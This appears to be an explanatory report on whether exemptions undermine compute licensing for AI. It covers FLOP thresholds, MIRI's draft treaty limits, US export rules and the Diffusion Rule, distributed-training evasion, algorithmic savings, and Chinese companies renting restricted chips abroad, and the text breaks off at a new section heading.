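# Would exemptions from compute licensing undermine its effectiveness?

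## What is compute licensing, and who can fall outside it?

Compute licensing requires anyone who wants to buy, rent out or use a large amount of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI) to get government permission first. Most of the compute used to train and run AI models comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, housed by the thousand in data centres. The United States already requires licences to export the most powerful of these chips. Neither the US nor the European Union requires a licence to train a large model within its borders, although members of the US Congress have proposed it.

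Every compute licensing scheme leaves some actors outside it, either because the rules exempt them or because they operate without a licence they should hold. Whether that ruins the scheme depends on how much compute these actors can get and on what the licence is for.

### Why regulators look to compute

An AI model needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) bases the case for regulating compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect the training of an advanced system because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, a few firms, often just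 one, dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design and manufacturing equipment, so a licensing authority has only a few companies to monitor.

The amount of compute matters because it roughly tracks a model's ability. Heim and colleagues estimate that the compute used for leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, and researchers have found that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. This is particularly useful for licensing, because a regulator has to grant or refuse permission before there is a finished model to test.

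"Compute" can refer to two different quantities. The size of a training run is a total, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic), while the power of a chip is a rate, measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rate would then be the car's speed. A licence to train limits the total. A licence to own chips limits only the rate, so slow chips could still complete a large training run if left running for long enough.

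Compute is an imprecise measure of danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that there should be a way to update it.

### What a licence can attach to

A government can require permission when someone acquires chips, when a company rents them out, or when a developer runs a large training job. As of December 2026, the law differs greatly across these three activities.

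Licences to acquire chips exist only for exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Ohio needs no such licence.

Rules on renting compute are newer. Compute providers, from the largest cloud firms to small marketplaces, sell remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A provider whose customers are all American or French can rent out any amount of compute.

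Training is subject to many compute thresholds but, so far, no general licence. Among the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but can start the training run without prior approval, which a licence would require.

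American attempts at regulation have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and places its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. These laws require disclosure, so a developer in California that complies with SB 53 must give the state and the public certain information but can still train any model it wants.

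At the federal level there was still no binding statute in early December 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with Trump in September, and a new Democratic Congress that intends to legislate from January. The bills on offer ask for quite different things:

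- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a power to stop work already under way. Nobody would have to ask first.
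- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a narrower brake. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline of 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists among his proposals a mandatory risk assessment before training and government authority to block models that fail safety tests.
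- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the nearest thing to a true licence. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place.

Accounts differ slightly on how far that last bill goes. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permitting process in which the new department would decide, and keep revising, what counts as "advanced". The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders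 and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers only to "clear rules and model review processes". The bill was still in committee in early November. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that Sanders means to revive it in January. However, Trump has opposed anything that might slow the industry, and the bill would need his signature or a majority large enough to override his veto.

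There is no working example of a domestic training licence to study. Disclosure thresholds are a partial substitute, since a line at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP leaves the same developers outside whether those who cross it must file a form or obtain a permit. They also share a weakness in practice. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have so far relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none has built an independent technical means of checking them, although Pistillo and colleagues count it as an advantage of compute that outsiders can verify the figure after training.

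### Five kinds of exemption

An exemption is a gap that the drafters wrote into the rules, either as a stated exception or by regulating only what falls on one side of a line. Exemptions differ in what qualifies someone for them.

- Amount. Below some quantity of compute the rule does not apply. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays under the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Drafters disagree enormously about where such a line belongs: a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start supervising clusters of chips above the equivalent of just 16 H100s.
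- Actor. The rule passes over certain organisations, usually small ones. Anthropic's framework, on Baker Botts' account, would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with no sales and a $900 million research budget could train a very large model and remain outside.
- Use. Certain purposes need no licence. The November 2026 BIS rule leaves out "commercial recommender systems", the software with which shops and social networks choose what to show people, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. An exemption like this is only as good as somebody's knowledge of what the chips are doing, because a chip that ranks videos can usually train a language model too.
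- Place. Export licences apply to listed destinations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil joined the American list in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), because BIS saw a risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there would pass chips on to prohibited countries. Washington had earlier planned to leave almost no gap of this kind. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) recounts.
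- Openness. Some rules go easier on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The EU's AI Act relieves developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence of some documentation duties. It takes that relief away once the model counts as a systemic risk, so the exemption by openness stops where the exemption by amount does.

Real rules combine these categories. The licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries is based on place, but it also depends on the buyer, because companies with American headquarters are exempt.

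### Unregistered actors

An unregistered actor is someone the rules cover who operates without the required licence. It will soon be clear whether the November 2026 rule has any, because data centre operators who were already serving the restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator who ignores the deadline will go from lawful to unregistered while using the same chips for the same customers.

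Exempt actors and unregistered actors call for different remedies. A government can estimate the size of an exemption before passing the law and shrink it afterwards by lowering the threshold. With unregistered actors, someone has to find them, perhaps through the checks that compute providers make on their customers, and someone has to have the power to punish them. Lowering a threshold also brings more people under the rule, and some of them will not apply for a licence, either because they haven't heard of the change or because they choose to evade it. A scheme with tiny exemptions can therefore have many unregistered actors, and a regulator who looked only at the text of the law would miss them.

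### Three aims, three standards

Whether compute licensing is effective depends on its aim. It has at least three plausible aims, and some can be achieved despite much more leakage than others.

The most modest aim is to see who holds large amounts of compute. A gap harms this aim roughly in proportion to the compute it hides. If the government knows where 95 percent of the chips are, it has most of what it wanted, although it will worry about who has the rest. Transactions exempt from licensing can also still be subject to reporting. American buyers in the five newly listed countries need no licence, but the exporter must report the transaction, so that exemption barely affects this aim.

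A second aim is to prevent unapproved actors from carrying out very large training runs. For this aim, the total amount of exempt compute matters less than how much of it one actor can use for a single run. A thousand exempt university clusters are harmless as long as nobody can combine them, but one exempt company with a large enough data centre is enough to defeat the aim. The American-headquarters exemption is therefore more serious, unless being headquartered in the United States is assumed to count as approval.

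The most ambitious aim of compute licensing is to prevent every dangerous use of AI. Even the smallest gap in licensing matters for this aim if it leaves someone enough compute to do harm. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a threshold that easily separates large developers from small ones may not separate dangerous users from safe ones at all.

Whether a gap in a licensing rule matters depends on the regulator's goal. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed humans at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, which is under a hundredth of the EU's threshold and under a thousandth of California's. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool and nobody proposes to ban it, but suppose that a model trained with the same amount of compute were good at designing pathogens. Both thresholds would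 miss it. That would not matter to a regulator who wants to know where the big clusters are, because a run that small does not need one, or to a regulator who wants to stop unapproved developers from training the very largest models. But if the regulator had promised to prevent every dangerous use, the rule would have failed. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would be a clumsy fix, because the rule would then also catch harmless models of similar size.

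## How much AI work fits inside an exemption?

An exemption by amount usually limits how much chip power someone can buy or rent without a licence, while most thresholds in AI law count the total FLOP of a training run. One formula connects the two:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP per second) with 16-bit numbers. Training runs achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day and would need 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

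Three limits from actual rules and proposals show how much more an exemption can allow:

- 16 H100s. This is the largest cluster that could go unmonitored under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.
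- 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a data centre abroad can rent this much to a Chinese company before its chips need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a buyer in most countries import this much each year without a licence.

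US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Time needed for a training run on H100s at 40 percent utilisation:

| Limit | H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
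| MIRI draft treaty | 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 758 | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule exception | 1,700 | 17 days | 172 days | 4.7 years |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. With 1,700 H100s, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about two months, GPT-4's about a year, and GPT-5's just over three years. With 16 H100s, even DeepSeek-V3's would take more than 16 years.

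These times depend on the assumed utilisation and number format. MIRI assumes 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, so it calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than five. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the number of bits halves. Together, these assumptions make every run 2.5 times faster, so 1,700 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks and 10^26 in under two years. MIRI calls its parameters "realistic but optimistic".

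Few developers would wait five years for a model, and Rahman assumes that no run would last more than two. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 chips could perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, 758 chips 1.9 × 10^25 and 1,700 chips 4.2 × 10^25. Both American limits therefore leave room for a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not for one above California's 10^26. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep unapproved actors away from only the very largest runs, but not if the aim is also to stop them from training a model like GPT-4.

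### Why MIRI chose such low limits

MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs and chips separately. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would start lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

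MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can establish what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take either. Gains on the training task are predictable, but it is hard to translate them into real abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

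Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also says that leading models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or carrying out AI research. MIRI therefore sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and far below that used for frontier models, even though it doesn't consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. The margin partly allows for delay, since MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after the draft's publication, when the same compute would produce a better model.

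The other two FLOP limits have more practical reasons. When MIRI wrote the draft, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them publicly. Governments could not recall those copies even with a treaty, so the 10^23 limit is meant to stop people from improving them substantially. The 10^22 limit is meant to exempt hobbyists. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and on MIRI's assumptions it takes 16 H100s about a week to train one.

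The limit on chips mostly follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s can quickly reach the monitored range of training compute but need two years to reach the banned range, which MIRI thinks is long enough to be impractical and perhaps to attract attention. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own more by accident. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has.

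Clusters that small may be hard to find. The draft estimates that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that detection is unclear at 1,000 and may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Regulators may therefore miss clusters much larger than the exemption allows. An unregistered cluster of 5,000 H100s would have more than 300 times as many chips as the limit permits and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months. If inspectors cannot find that cluster, lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8 would not affect it.

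### Is 16 chips too strict?

After MIRI published the draft, a reader objected in an online discussion that the 16-chip limit was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so the treaty could allow more chips. If the goal was to ensure that an unmonitored cluster would need fifty years to match those runs, and algorithms became ten times more efficient, a limit of about 64 chips would be enough.

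MIRI replied that it and the reader disagreed mainly about what size of training run to prevent. The reader wanted to prevent runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wanted to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, which are 500 times smaller. MIRI also pointed out that 8-bit training would halve the reader's training times.

If one accepts the ban at 10^24 FLOP, MIRI is right about the chips. On its assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months, an ordinary length for a training project. The reader's allowance for better algorithms, a tenfold gain over fifty years, also looks too small, since at the rate MIRI cites, a gain of that size takes about two years. But MIRI's treaty would ban the research that produces such gains, and if that ban worked, the allowance might be sensible.

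The ban's threshold of 10^24 is much harder to defend as a precise number. MIRI says that it is a guess and that negotiators could change it. Anyone who thinks the models of 2025 were safe, and that training more like them would stay safe, has a good reason to want a higher threshold. But they would be relying on nobody finding a much better way to use the same compute.

### The exception for small buyers in the Diffusion Rule

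The US government defined "small" much more generously. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement had several exceptions, and BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* sets out the one for small buyers. It allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, as long as neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

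The drafters anticipated obvious ways to get around the limit. It applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries, and it covered purchases from all exporters together. Exporters could not ship through distributors, according to a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. The exception also did not cover passing the chips on within a country.

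The exemption also required the buyer to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 200 H100s, and buyers had to report when they reached the annual maximum. BIS would therefore have had a list of small buyers even though they didn't need a licence, and could have looked for suspicious patterns, although it would have depended on the buyers' own declarations.

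The notice to exporters described the quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", which was fair for one buyer in one year. In early 2025 no publicly known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, and 1,700 H100s would have taken 4.7 years to get there. But the allowance renewed every January. A buyer who took the full amount at the start of each year would own 3,400 H100s in the second year and 5,100 in the third, and by adding them to the same project would reach 10^26 FLOP after about two years and seven months. A buyer who took the full amount in December and again in January could have 3,400 within weeks. The rule would have needed a limit on total holdings as well, because an annual limit restricts only how fast a buyer's holdings grow.

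The exception was also large compared with national quotas. Most countries outside the US and its closest allies each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. About 29 buyers using their full allowance would together have received as much as one country's quota.

We can't know how many would have done so, because BIS never enforced the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. BIS deleted the exception along with the rest of the rule in November 2026, as Holland & Knight note. With no worldwide licence requirement in force, buyers had no reason to split orders or set up new companies. The exception is a useful example of careful drafting, but it isn't evidence of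 how buyers respond to such a limit.

### Pooling

Ten buyers with 1,700 H100s each could all be within the limit. If they used their combined 17,000 H100s for the same training run at the same utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 172 days, while one buyer alone would take 4.7 years.

How easily exempt allowances can be combined depends on whose chips the rule counts together. The Diffusion Rule added up everything that one parent company received. Ten unrelated companies would each have had a full allowance, and the exception itself did not limit how many of them could rent their chips to the same customer, as long as neither the customer nor the use was on the general list of prohibitions. A company from certain favoured countries could also count the chips it bought against the allowance of whoever would operate them, so on the face of it one owner could use several operators' allowances.

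The BIS rule of November 2026 adds up the compute that a data centre and any linked data centres supply to one customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A customer who combined several rented sites for one training run would probably make them linked data centres. But each provider knows only what it supplies. Ten sites just below the limit would offer about 7,600 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 386 days, and no single provider would necessarily notice that the sites had been combined.

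MIRI's draft has the broadest test. It counts chips together if they are in the same place, if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second (faster than almost any connection outside a data centre), or if they work together over a network. Under the last criterion, no one could lawfully pool exempt clusters for a run above the limits, however slow the connection between them. This could be hard to enforce, because an inspector who finds one small cluster may have no way to prove that it is part of a larger group.

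### What MIRI's simulation found

Until recently, slow connections seemed to offer some protection against pooling. Developers train large models in one or a few data centres because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. Researchers have since found ways to train with much less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list "compute structuring" among the resulting risks. The phrase recalls the banking offence of structuring, which means splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid having it reported.

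Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulation to test the institute's own treaty. In the simulation, a well-funded developer could exceed various FLOP thresholds within two years by spreading the work over many sites, each small enough to escape registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

Costs rise so steeply because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. At 10^25 FLOP, spreading the work out costs about three times as much as using one data centre. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the compute by ten and the cost by more than a hundred. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would also be only as good as one from an efficient central run of about 2 × 10^25. Small sites are therefore a serious problem for a treaty with a threshold of 10^24, which a small company could afford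 to cross. They are a much smaller problem for a rule at 10^26, where evasion would cost billions of dollars and still produce a model well behind the frontier.

All of this comes from a simulation of training, and its larger runs are bigger than any in the experiments it is based on. Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic about what an evader could achieve. After seeing results from Covenant-72B, a model trained in a distributed way, Rahman changed one of the simulation's settings in the evader's favour. The costs could well fall further, since Google and others are still improving these methods.

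MIRI responded by changing its definition of a covered cluster, which owners must register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition measured only computing speed. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory on its AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means the training needs five times as many sites.

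The extra cost alone would not deter a government, or even a fairly large company. The number of sites is probably a stronger deterrent. MIRI expects that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, any of whom could report it. The treaty would protect and reward whistleblowers, let the US and China demand inspections, and start with a search for existing chips, which would leave few to hide. Rahman also recommends searching financial records for the purchases (forensic accounting).

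MIRI concludes that an evader would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This seems plausible for a run that needs thousands of sites, but less convincing for one of 10^24 FLOP, which costs too little to involve many sites or people. The argument also depends on a treaty with intrusive powers. A country that copied the 16-chip limit into an ordinary licensing law, without the search for existing chips or the inspections, would get much less protection from it.

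### Better algorithms

A limit also weakens over time, even if everyone obeys it, because algorithms improve. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years, and the five-year job on 16 H100s would take less than seven months. Someone who waited two years to start would finish almost two and a half years earlier than someone who started at once.

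How fast this happens is disputed. MIRI says more recent data point to a "much faster" trend than threefold a year, but it gives no figure. After two years, the five-year job would still take 15 months if the yearly gain were twofold, but only 18 days if it were tenfold. Averages can also mislead, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. A regulator who revised the limit on a fixed schedule could be two years behind after a single discovery.

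Some savings do not require any new discovery. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four established techniques that improve a model without adding much, or anything, to the training compute that a threshold counts:

- Fine-tuning, or further training on specially chosen data. It usually adds little general ability, but Pistillo and Villalobos find a measurable gain once it exceeds about 14 percent of the original compute. They propose counting it above 15 percent.
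- Reuse of an existing model to train a new one, for example by having the new model learn from the old one's outputs. This can save up to a factor of ten.
- Expansion, which means enlarging a trained model instead of starting again. It saves between 20 and 76 percent.
- Heavier use of compute when the model answers questions. Spending 100 to 1,000 times more at that stage can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute.

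A tenfold saving in compute helps an exempt developer as much as adding nine partners with 1,700 chips each. With a suitable model to start from, a 172-day run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a model comparable to one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The last technique is harder to exploit on a small cluster, because the same chips have to run the model afterwards and each answer takes far more compute. That would ruin a business with millions of users, but it might not matter to someone who needs only a few good answers. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, so the exact savings are uncertain.

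Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a regulator multiply the compute of a reused model by up to ten before comparing it with the threshold, and make similar corrections for expansion and for the compute a model uses to produce answers. The EU's AI Act already refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, but they argue that it doesn't make clear what happens when the starting model was itself below the threshold. Such corrections help with a threshold on training runs but not with a limit on chips, because the owner of an exempt cluster doesn't have to tell anyone what it trains.

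The simplest way to protect a limit on chips is to keep lowering it. According to MIRI's draft, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold a year if research continued. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fourth year the treaty would have to cover people's PCs. MIRI considers this morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. This concern is the main reason the draft restricts algorithm research as well as compute.

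A government that only wants to license compute may not need to go so far. Better algorithms also help licensed developers, who have far more chips to use them on. If the aim is to keep unlicensed actors a certain distance behind the frontier, a limit of 1,700 chips does not have to shrink every year, and could even grow as licensed clusters do. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability from everyone without a licence, a fixed exemption will eventually be large enough to develop it, however large licensed clusters become.

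## What happened when renting restricted chips needed no licence?

From October 2022 until November 2026, a gap in US export rules meant that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them without one in someone else's data centre abroad. Lawyers and data centre operators widely treated this as legal. Unlike an exemption by amount, the gap had no ceiling, and by 2026 Chinese companies were probably renting the equivalent of about a million H100s.

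### How the gap arose

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that renting out computing power over a network falls outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit anything to the user. The opinion still stood in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of AI chips to China.

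A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on sales. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips even to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review, 2026). A Shanghai company therefore could not order H100s for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it could apparently rent them there from a Singaporean company without one.

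The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 might have closed the gap, but accounts differ on how strict it would have been. Jacobs writes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that it would have made leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers a violation. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, credits it with only "limited steps". Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, said in Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which could have included a ban on Chinese use.

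BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That month it also published guidance warning American companies to take steps against the use of their chips to train Chinese models, but it did not require a licence for renting chips.

Dropping the rule also caused confusion about sales. The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked BIS whether the requirement was still in force (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, a year later, that it was (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). Until then, some exporters weren't sure whether they needed a licence even to sell chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

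The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and a revised version in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Act would redefine exports to include remote access, which would let BIS require licences for cloud services abroad and inside the United States. The revised version has not passed the Senate either and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

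BIS then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

### How much Chinese companies rented

The first reported deals were small and rather secretive. The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution* describes brokers who took payment in Bitcoin to hide their customers' identities. In June 2024 one broker persuaded investors from Dubai and the United States to put 300 servers with H100s in Australia, and by August a company in Beijing was using them.

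In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers at a data centre there. The company had first signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore, but when Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead. Mint reports that both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny.

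Larger customers followed, and they were much more open about it:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tan reports that it trained AI systems for finance and science on them.
- Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. It also had a reported five-year lease on 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, which Oracle cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns.
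- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to be the main tenant of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The operator of those sites, DayOne, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one unnamed short-video company, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes to be ByteDance.
- Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was negotiating in 2026 for clusters of at least 8,000 chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

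The Australian deal involved about 2,400 chips, at eight chips per server. The lease that Oracle cancelled two and a half years later was roughly 40 times larger.

Nobody has a complete list of such contracts, so every total is an estimate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, gave each known cluster a range of plausible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. The median estimate, which ChinaTalk considered highly uncertain, was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That median was more than a third of China's estimated total of 2.8 million, and more than China had from any one of smuggling, legal purchases or its own chipmakers.

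*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, instead gives a lower bound of about 670,000 and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists had confirmed. The upper bound is an estimate of all the AI compute commercially available to rent anywhere, so the true figure would be that high only if Chinese companies had rented all of it. According to the paper, the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

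The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a third estimate in October, before the November rule. It put remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

In a newer estimate, from late November, ChinaTalk found that Chinese companies could use about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of rented compute to train the most advanced models. Rented compute makes up a third of China's compute for such training and about a fifth of its total. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share of the total at over a third, but it has since built a new model of China's compute, so the drop doesn't show that companies rented less.

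These figures agree more closely than one might expect, but they partly rely on the same evidence. ChinaTalk's first estimate and the lower bound from May both start from reported deals, so both include unreported deals only as a guess. A million is a reasonable central figure, but it could easily be off by half a million in either direction.

Even so, the gap in the rules clearly gave Chinese companies a lot of extra compute. On ChinaTalk's April figures, renting added almost 60 percent to what they had from all other sources combined. If renting is only a fifth of the total, it added 25 percent. In April ChinaTalk doubted that the companies could use much of the rented compute for large training runs, because of delays over long distances. But according to Jacobs, the Financial Times had already reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore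 and Malaysia, and ChinaTalk's November estimate treats the rented clusters as suitable for such work.

### How much of this did the sales ban cause?

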